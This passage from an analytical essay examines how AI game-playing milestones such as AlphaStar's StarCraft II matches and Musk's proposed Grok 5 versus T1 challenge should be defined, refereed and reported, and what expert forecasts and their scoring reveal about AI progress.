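The survey counts a task as feasible if a laboratory could complete it in less than a year, so a task that a laboratory has completed was already feasible throughout the preceding year. AlphaStar's victory over MaNa in December 2018 therefore shows that beating him under the December conditions had been feasible since late December 2017 at the latest.

Nobody could have shown this at the time, and even the people building the program were unsure. According to Korzekwa's timeline, Oriol Vinyals said in March 2018 that he did not know whether DeepMind's program would be able to beat the best players. At BlizzCon on November 3, he showed videos of its progress, including wins against the game's hardest built-in opponent. When someone asked whether people could play it that day, he said it was "still a bit early in the research". The program beat TLO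 5–0 less than six weeks later.

It is even harder to show that something is not feasible. After the ladder trial, DeepMind declared the StarCraft II challenge complete, which left it with little reason to arrange a match with a top-ten player. Metaculus' answer correctly describes what happened by 2023, but it is weak evidence about what a laboratory could have done. The survey's condition that the program play from video has the same problem. In 2019, Korzekwa's impression from talking to people who knew more about machine learning was that adding this ability was not out of reach.

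Seven years later, a leading laboratory could probably build such a program within a year if it tried. AlphaStar already played at Grandmaster level with a camera restriction, and programs such as Lumine have since played fast modern games from the screen alone. But nobody has announced such a project, so well-informed people could disagree with this judgment, and there would be no match result to settle the question.

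A feasibility criterion is still useful because it measures what the technology can do even when laboratories lose interest in a game, as they did with StarCraft II. A criterion that requires a demonstration also depends on laboratories' motivation, but people can check whether it has been met. Feasibility works well enough for a survey, where respondents only give opinions, but a demonstration is better for a bet or a forecasting contest, where someone eventually has to declare a result.

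### Who should decide

DeepMind judged AlphaStar's success itself. It introduced the program as "the first artificial intelligence to defeat a top professional player" and later announced that it had completed the challenge. A laboratory knows the most about its own program, including which version played and what information it received, but it also has the strongest interest in a favorable verdict. The Escapist quoted DeepMind's announcement and disputed its statement that the matches were played without any game restrictions.

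The game's publisher has some of the same information. Blizzard ran the servers and matchmaking system for the ladder trial, so it could confirm which accounts belonged to AlphaStar and how many games they had played. A publisher can also fix the version of the game and provide a copy that records every command. But publishers are rarely neutral. Blizzard was DeepMind's partner in the project, and a famous match between a human and a machine is good advertising for a game whoever wins.

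An independent referee could make checks that spectators and forecasters cannot. The referee could inspect the connection between the game and the program to make sure that a program that supposedly sees only the screen isn't also receiving a list of units. The laboratory could also give the referee a cryptographic hash of the program's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Comparing the hash before and after each game would show whether the laboratory had replaced the program during a series. This arrangement costs money and requires giving an outsider access to the laboratory's systems, which the laboratory may refuse if it considers them secret.

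A forecasting site has little stake in who wins and can publish its rule before the match, but it has to rely on what others report. It cannot inspect a program, and if the only evidence for a 4–1 score is a forum post, it has to accept the post or ignore it. It may also have to interpret vague wording in its own rule. Metaculus had to decide whether the December matches were impressive, a decision that affected 258 forecasters.

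In the best arrangement, someone without a stake in the match writes the rule in advance, a referee confirms that both sides followed it, and the laboratory and publisher supply the records. The laboratory would not decide whether its own program had won, though it could still make broader claims about what the victory means.

### Replays, blind games and reports

DeepMind released the replays of all eleven games against TLO and MaNa, and much of what outsiders know about those matches comes from the replays. Korzekwa used them to challenge DeepMind's claim that its program played at human speed.

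But the December replays record only what the players did, not what AlphaStar received as input, how much it had trained, or whether DeepMind had played other matches. Korzekwa had to do a great deal of work to interpret even the speed, and he expected such comparisons to be harder still in fields such as driving, where nobody has a complete record of both sides' actions.

Blind play on the ladder was another safeguard because it kept opponents from using tricks that would only work against a program. Korzekwa points out that it also gave DeepMind a reason to keep AlphaStar's speed believably human, since superhuman control would have revealed the program and spoiled the trial.

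AlphaStar's disguise was imperfect. After their games, players noticed that certain opponents never used control groups, and Korzekwa knew of no strong human player who does without them. AlphaStar didn't need them because it could select any units directly. DeepMind could have had it select units the way people do, which would have made the program harder to spot and the comparison with humans fairer.

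Blind play also puts human players at a disadvantage. On the day of the January broadcast, TLO defended MaNa's performance in a post that Fortune (2019) reproduced, writing that it was very difficult to face an opponent that plays completely differently from a human when you have no experience with it. Ladder players had the same difficulty but did not know its cause, so they had no reason to study the program or change how they played.

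The public also had trouble following the trial as it happened. Korzekwa reports that accounts suspected of being AlphaStar won about 90 to 95 percent of their early games. DeepMind later reported that the final version won 61 of 90 games, or 68 percent. Both figures could be right, because a strong player on a new account first meets weaker opponents and wins less often as its rating rises. Someone who saw only the early games would have greatly overestimated the program. By the time Korzekwa published his article, the pages for those accounts no longer showed any results.

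The laboratory can keep a trial blind for the players and still let others check it. Before the trial, it could give a referee the list of accounts and the planned number of games, and afterwards it could publish every replay. Opponents would not know which games were part of the trial, and the laboratory could not drop an account that had done badly.

In 2020, Vanessa Volz and Boris Naujoks proposed guidelines for reporting how well game-playing programs perform, so that others could compare them without bias. People studying the AlphaStar matches had to gather much of this information from a blog post, a scientific paper, a question session on Reddit and replay files. When Korzekwa wrote about the ladder trial in September 2019, DeepMind had not yet published AlphaStar's speed limit, so he estimated it from games he only suspected AlphaStar had played.

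Good reporting lets people judge a match's fairness by their own criteria, whether they care only about the score or rule out any match in which the program lacked human-like vision. For a match like those with TLO and MaNa, the report would need to include every game played under the agreed conditions, the exact version of the program in each game, its input and speed limits, and what the opponents knew beforehand. If any of these were missing, at least one of the wordings discussed here would be impossible to apply.

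### The Grok 5 challenge

T1, the South Korean team that had just won the League of Legends world championship, accepted Musk's challenge by posting "We are ready, R U?", according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok*. Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, replied to Musk, "Let's discuss." In April 2026, International Business Times reported that Riot had not issued an official statement about helping to arrange the match. It also mentioned rumors, which xAI had not confirmed, that unusually successful accounts on the Korean server were connected to AI training.

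By November 10, 2026, xAI had not released Grok 5, and there were no reports of the match taking place. That day Musk was still discussing Grok 4.8, an earlier model that was also unreleased. He predicted that Grok 5 "should exceed" Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). That would be January or February 2027, so a match in 2026 would probably require an unfinished version of Grok 5.

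It is also no longer clear which team the AI would have to beat. T1 was the obvious choice when Musk asked for the best human team, but it lost its semifinal at the 2026 world championship, according to The Korea Daily's *Faker — Reflecting on 2026 Season and Learning from Defeat at Worlds* (2026). The Chinese team Bilibili Gaming won 3–1, according to the Russian sports site Championat's *«Я вернусь сильнее»* (2026), and was due to play Gen.G in the final on November 14. T1 would still be one of the strongest teams in the world, but a victory over it would no longer clearly meet Musk's wording.

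Musk's conditions on vision are the strictest anyone has proposed for such a match, but they are looser than they sound. International Business Times describes a limit of 20/20 vision, which is normal human sharpness. A person with 20/20 vision can distinguish details about one-sixtieth of a degree apart. At a distance of 60 centimeters, that is

600 mm × tan(1/60°) ≈ 0.17 mm.

On a typical 24-inch high-definition monitor, each pixel is about 0.28 millimeters wide, so a camera with 20/20 vision could make out each one. A human sees sharply across only about two degrees, or roughly two centimeters of the screen. A camera that is equally sharp everywhere would let Grok 5 read the whole screen at once, including the small overview map that human players have to keep glancing at.

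The limits on speed are also vague. Lee Sang-hyeok, the T1 captain known as Faker, discussed them on a South Korean television program with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo. According to the Chinese-language NOWnews article *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話*, Lee Sedol warned that the match would be extremely dangerous for Faker if Grok 5 played without restrictions, because humans react with a delay and an AI does not. Faker answered that the two sides would limit reaction speed. He thought a match would be meaningless if the program could dodge every ability instantly, and he wanted judgment and movement to decide it.

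The reported conditions do not give a number for the reaction-time limit or specify whether it would apply to the average reaction or the fastest. They also do not mention accuracy, which matters because players often aim abilities at moving opponents.

It is also unclear who the five players on Grok's side would be. TweakTown assumes a setup with five computers and five cameras, all connected to Grok 5. If one model received all five camera feeds, it would have the same advantage OpenAI Five got from sharing observations. Five separate copies that could communicate only by speech would be closer to a human team but harder to coordinate, and coordination is a large part of what makes professional teams good.

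Musk said Grok 5 was designed to play any game "just by reading the instructions and experimenting", but the match conditions do not require it to learn League of Legends that way. "Experimenting" could also mean anything from a few hundred games to the equivalent of OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play. The ban on data feeds seems to apply to the match, so xAI could perhaps still use them in training. A win would support Musk's claim about general ability if the model had learned from the instructions and a few weeks of ordinary play. If it had trained extensively on League of Legends, a win would mostly repeat what OpenAI and Tencent did in similar games, though with much more human-like input.

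The conditions leave open several other matters that would affect the result:

- how many games the teams play, and whether T1 can study earlier games by the same version
- which champions are available and which version of League of Legends the teams use
- whether xAI may change the model between games
- who checks the cameras, the speed limits and the connection to the game

The number of games could change who wins. If T1 had a 60 percent chance of winning each game against Grok 5, Grok would have a 40 percent chance of winning a single exhibition game and a 32 percent chance of winning a best-of-five series. The press could report either win as a victory over the best humans.

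If 2026 ends without a match, a forecaster who predicted that Grok 5 would not beat T1 that year will have been right. That outcome will be evidence about xAI's schedule and Musk's promises, but not about how well Grok 5 would have played.

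## What these milestones have shown about progress in AI

Many people followed the StarCraft II and Dota 2 matches to learn about AI more than about the games. The usual argument from a victory to a conclusion about AI goes as follows:

1. Playing StarCraft II as well as the best humans takes planning, deception and judgment under uncertainty.
2. A program has beaten the best humans at StarCraft II.
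3. Therefore, the program can plan, deceive and judge under uncertainty.

People often go further and conclude that AI as a whole has come closer to human abilities.

The second premise is shaky because AlphaStar's only reported victory over one of the very best players, Serral, is poorly documented. But AlphaStar did beat a professional Protoss player 5–0, and it later reached Grandmaster rank with limits on its speed and view. If professionals need to plan to play at that level, the argument still has some force with a weaker second premise, and it then depends mostly on the first.

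### Whether the game needs what it seems to need

Korzekwa ended his analysis of AlphaStar with two possibilities and did not choose between them. Either AI can plan far ahead, solve basic problems in game theory, balance priorities and develop tactics that work, or some tasks that seem to require these abilities do not, "at least not at a high level".

The first premise is easier to defend for humans than for programs. People cannot follow everything in a real-time game, so they have to decide in advance what matters and set traps for an opponent whose attention is also limited. A program without those limits may win in other ways, as Deep Blue did at chess by searching more positions than any human could.

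**Planning.** AlphaStar's networks already outranked 84 percent of players when they had only learned to imitate people. They were mostly repeating plans that people had worked out, which is apparently enough to play well above the average. Practice in the league took AlphaStar much further, but some of its rewards there were still for following human choices.

OpenAI Five is better evidence of planning than AlphaStar because it trained without human games to copy. Both programs planned if planning means taking actions whose benefits come minutes later. It is less clear whether they planned in the sense of comparing possible futures before acting, as a Go program does in its search. Neither program used such a search, and match results cannot show whether their networks had learned to do something similar internally.

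The JEV-Star experiments with language models suggest that explicit planning helps in StarCraft II, since the system began to beat strong built-in opponents only after it gained a planner. Its interface had also improved, so the planner may not be the only cause.

Winning does not show that a program can deceive by reasoning about what its opponent believes. In the simplified rush game, the attacker keeps the defender guessing by rushing one time in six. The attacker only has to rush at the right frequency and hide each choice, without any idea of what the defender believes. A professional who fakes an attack on one base to draw the enemy army away from another is usually thinking about the opponent's beliefs. A program may make the same move because similar moves led to wins in training, and it would still mislead the opponent.

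The evidence on AI judgment under uncertainty is mixed. AlphaStar beat strong players without seeing through the fog of war, so it must have handled missing information reasonably well. But it also kept using tactics that were failing and blocked itself into its own base. Korzekwa notes that game-playing programs had shown similar flaws for many years, including in the original StarCraft. AlphaStar's judgment seems to have been good in situations like those it had trained on, but poor in some that any professional would handle.

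The conditions of a match affect how strongly a win supports the conclusion. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a program can plan well. The observer also thinks it would win 80 percent of the time if it can plan and 40 percent of the time if it can't, since speed might be enough. After a win, the probability that it can plan is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67.

Now suppose that strict limits on speed lower these chances to 60 and 10 percent. A win then raises the probability to 0.86. The numbers are invented, but they show why a win under strict limits is stronger evidence of planning, even though such wins are less common. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often a program with the ability would win than one without it.

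Even if AlphaStar could plan, it could do so only in StarCraft II. It could not have played Dota 2, let alone organized a project. Language models, by contrast, could write essays and computer code well before any of them could beat a strong built-in opponent at StarCraft II. Skill at the game and broader ability have each appeared without the other, which is strong evidence against treating one as a measure of the other.

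For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in late 2019 and found no significant correlation between when a researcher expected various milestones and when the same researcher expected human-level machine intelligence. Each person forecast only three milestones, so the survey could have missed a weak correlation.

### What researchers expected

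In the 2016 survey, machine learning researchers estimated when a program would be able to beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, playing from video of the screen. Each researcher answered one of two versions of the question, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers to both. One group gave the number of years until the task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible, and the other gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

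| Survey | Forecast for StarCraft II |
|---|---|
| 2016, asked for years | 10 percent by 2018, 50 percent by 2021, 90 percent by 2026 |
| 2016, asked for probabilities | 70 percent by 2026, 90 percent by 2036, 99 percent by 2066 |
| 2022 | 50 percent by 2025 |
| 2023 | 50 percent within ten years |

The wording alone changed the probability for 2026 from 90 to 70 percent. Only 24 people answered the question, so each figure is probably based on about a dozen answers. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues got their estimate of six years for the same task by averaging the respondents' probability curves, while the five years in the table is a simple median.

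In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible, as the 2016 survey had, to make the forecasts easier to check. This condition is harder to meet, since a laboratory has to choose to do the task and announce the result. Yet respondents gave earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of the 18 milestones that both surveys covered.

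The figure for 2022 comes from Alexander's article *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compares that year's survey with the one from 2016. In the six years between surveys, the predicted date for StarCraft II became four years later, moving from 2021 to 2025. (Alexander gives the earlier date as 2020, but five years from 2016 is 2021.) Across all 32 tasks, the median delay was three years. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give much the same number whenever someone asks. If they all did this, every predicted date would have become six years later.

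In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about StarCraft again, surveying 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023. Each task received around 250 estimates, far more than in 2016. StarCraft II was not among the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, so they thought it would more likely than not be feasible by about 2033.

By the summer of 2026, ten years after the first survey, no program had publicly met the StarCraft condition. Whether the 90 percent forecast was wrong depends on whether a task can count as feasible before anyone has done it.

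AlphaStar's first victories were not much of a surprise. In Korzekwa's small survey of early 2019, eight people said they had expected a program that strong around that time, seven had expected it later and one earlier. Their average expected date, weighted by expertise, was nine months after the actual one. They answered after the announcement, so hindsight may have affected their memories. But if the victories came roughly when people expected them, they were not a strong reason to revise beliefs about how fast AI was advancing.

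### How one verdict changed the experts' score

The Brier score for a set of forecasts is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, so perfect forecasts score 0 and giving every event a 50 percent chance scores 0.25.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, scored the forecasts for all 32 tasks. He counted a task as feasible only if an AI had publicly done it. Because the survey allowed a laboratory a year to do the task, he used what AI had done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, to judge which tasks had become feasible within five and a half years. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the survey, with a minimum of 10 percent. For example, if the experts gave a task a 10 percent chance within five years and a 50 percent chance within ten, he used 10 percent.

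Levermore first counted 10 of the 32 milestones as met, which gave the experts a Brier score of 0.19. He then changed StarCraft II from met to unmet, because he decided that "the best human players" meant the very best and not professionals in general. He also changed the milestone for explaining a program's moves in a computer game from unmet to met, because he decided that AI could now do this. The total stayed at 10, but the experts' Brier score rose to 0.21.

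The StarCraft verdict did not affect the score. The experts' forecast for that task was 50 percent, so it contributes (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 if the event happened and (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 if it did not. The whole change came from the task of explaining moves, which had a forecast of 10 percent. Its contribution rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Divided among 32 tasks, that increase raises the average by 0.025, from 0.1875 to 0.2125.

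Even a difference of 0.025 changes how good the experts look. Levermore estimated that they expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to happen in time. Someone who knew only this total and gave every task a 28 percent chance would have scored 0.216 with either set of verdicts. The experts did clearly better than that under the first set and about the same under the second. The conclusion that they could tell which tasks would come first therefore depends on one disputed judgment about explaining computer games.

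The rounding is somewhat unfair to the experts, because they may have meant well over 10 percent for a task they expected to become feasible in ten years. They also did better than blind guessing, since AI had done four of the eight tasks with a forecast of 50 percent or more, compared with six of the other 24. Levermore found that their score would have been worse if they had predicted every task 1.5 times sooner or 1.5 times later. He concluded that the results should slightly increase trust in the experts' remaining forecasts, but saw no clear reason to think that accuracy over a few years carries over to decades.

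Other judges disagreed with some of Levermore's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues judge that in March 2020 Agent57, a DeepMind program, met the milestone of beating professional game testers at all Atari games, while Levermore and Alexander both count it as unmet. Alexander counts the milestone of writing a high-school history essay that earns high marks as met in 2023, but Levermore does not. Levermore was also unsure of his total, and was 90 percent confident that the true number of milestones met was between 7 and 15.

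### How long programs took to reach professional level

Another measure of progress is how long programs took to go from beating beginners to beating the best players. Korzekwa (2020) estimated that this took about 21 years in StarCraft, from 1998 to 2018, and that programs reached beginner level almost immediately after the first attempts.

Korzekwa's estimate depends on his choice of dates. It starts in the year the original StarCraft was released and ends with AlphaStar's victory over MaNa in StarCraft II, a different game. The computer opponent that came with the original game had access to hidden information, so its results could not show when a fair program first beat a beginner. Korzekwa relied instead on private conversations with people who write StarCraft bots, and he calls the starting date uncertain. He labels AlphaStar's level "superhuman" in his table, but claims in the text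 only that it played at "a broadly high professional level".

A stricter end point would make the period much longer. If the program had to beat the best player in a well-documented match at human speed, the period would already have lasted 28 years and would still be running.

Progress during those 21 years was uneven. In 2013, fifteen years after the game's release, the best bots were still weaker than average amateurs on a competitive ladder. DeepMind and Blizzard announced their StarCraft II project in November 2016, and AlphaStar beat MaNa 25 months later. Anyone extrapolating from the first fifteen years would have expected professional level to take decades more. The time it took depended at least as much on when a large laboratory started working on the problem as on how hard the problem was.

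### Why milestones stay unmet

A milestone can also remain open because no well-funded laboratory is working on it. The clearest example from the 2016 survey is Angry Birds, a game where players knock down towers with a catapult. Researchers expected AI to beat the best humans at it by about 2020, sooner than at StarCraft II, but AI had not done so by 2023. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the task may have been feasible but that no large organization had tried. University teams with less computing power had won most of the annual competitions. The organizers instead thought that deep learning suited the game poorly because programs had only video to work from.

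StarCraft II and Dota 2 attracted large laboratories only briefly. OpenAI retired OpenAI Five as a competitor in April 2019, the month it beat OG. DeepMind declared its StarCraft II challenge complete after the ladder trial later that year, although AlphaStar's final ratings were below TLO's. When DeepMind returned to the game in 2023, it was not to play champions but to publish *AlphaStar Unplugged*, a study of learning from recorded games.

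Both laboratories probably stopped mainly because they had results they could present as successes. A second victory over champions would have brought less attention than the first and taught researchers less. It would also have been expensive, because training took weeks or months and the games kept changing. Another defeat would have weakened claims the laboratories had already made. OpenAI had also found another promising direction in language models, and released an early one, GPT-2, in 2019.

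When nobody is trying, an unmet milestone reveals little about what AI can do. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a task is feasible, but only a 20 percent chance that anyone would demonstrate it if it were. If no demonstration appears, the probability that the task is feasible falls only to

0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1) = 0.88.

If several competing laboratories would have had a 95 percent chance of demonstrating a feasible task, the same lack of a demonstration would lower the probability that the task is feasible to 0.31. StarCraft II since 2019 looks much more like the first case.

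General-purpose models improved rapidly over the same period. The table compares forecasts for several tasks with the judgments that Alexander and Levermore made in 2023.

| Task | Even chance by, 2016 survey | Even chance by, 2022 survey | Alexander's judgment | Levermore's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2021 | 2025 | Not met | Not met |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not met | Not met |
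| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | Met in 2019 | Met |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 2026 | 2025 | Met in 2021 | Met |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | Met in 2022 | Met |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | 2025 | Met in 2023 | Not met |

Levermore concluded that AI had advanced faster than experts expected in writing and coding but slower in games and robotics. Seven of the 32 tasks involve playing games, and he judged that AI had met only the poker milestone. Anyone using StarCraft II to track AI since 2019 would have seen almost no progress during some of the field's fastest years.

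The experts also underestimated how soon AI would manage some language tasks. ChatGPT came out three months after the 2022 survey ended and, according to Alexander, met five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years. They even gave poker a date eight years after a program had beaten top professionals, apparently because they did not know about that win. Alexander found only a weak correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order.

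### Games as tests of general-purpose models

Games still have advantages over written tests. A written test has fixed answers that can end up in a model's training data, while a good opponent changes the problem in every game. A written test also stops being useful for comparing models once they all answer nearly everything correctly, but a ladder can keep ranking players as long as they differ in strength. As Korzekwa notes, winning and losing are much easier to define than good driving or good novel writing.

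Korzekwa points out that a game's popularity is useful because it attracts extremely talented players and gives more people an intuitive sense of how hard the game is. Millions of people have lost at StarCraft II or League of Legends and can appreciate what it takes to beat a professional. By contrast, if an AI researcher invents a test on which humans score 60 percent, nobody has spent ten years trying to master it.

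These advantages have limits. Models can learn from the strategy guides and recorded matches available for popular games, so these games do not rule out memorization. Training on a game can also produce an excellent player that is no better at anything else. A match against champions usually consists of a few games and takes place once. Afterward, the program becomes unavailable and the game changes, so nobody can test the next model under the same conditions.

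Testing AI on games is also less expensive now than the older programs make it look. Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, and the Generals.io program both beat the best human players after cheap training. Small games like these let researchers study play under hidden information over hundreds of games against strong players. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI arranged that many games against champions. These small games do not test general ability, though, because each program learned only one.

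Recent evaluations of general-purpose models avoid this problem by testing the same model on several games, but they differ in what they test. *VideoGameBench* made models play from the screen image, usually without pausing, while *Orak* paused StarCraft II until the model had chosen an action. A low score in *VideoGameBench* may therefore come from poor vision or slow responses, and a high score in *Orak* doesn't measure speed. The same model could do badly in one and well in the other even though its ability to plan hadn't changed. Running one model under several conditions would be more informative, first with a paused game and structured data, then in real time, and then from the screen image alone. The drop in performance at each step would show which part of the task was difficult for the model.

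Elon Musk's challenge to T1 would be a poor test of his claim that Grok 5 can learn any game from its instructions, because the conditions do not limit practice. A task in the 2016 survey, playing an unfamiliar computer game as well as a novice after less than ten minutes, is much closer to that claim. According to AI Impacts, respondents who answered in years gave this an even chance of being feasible by 2026, while those who answered in probabilities gave it 25 percent. By 2022, the date for an even chance had moved to 2032. Researchers could run this test without a champion or an agreement with a publisher, and could repeat it with a new game for every model.
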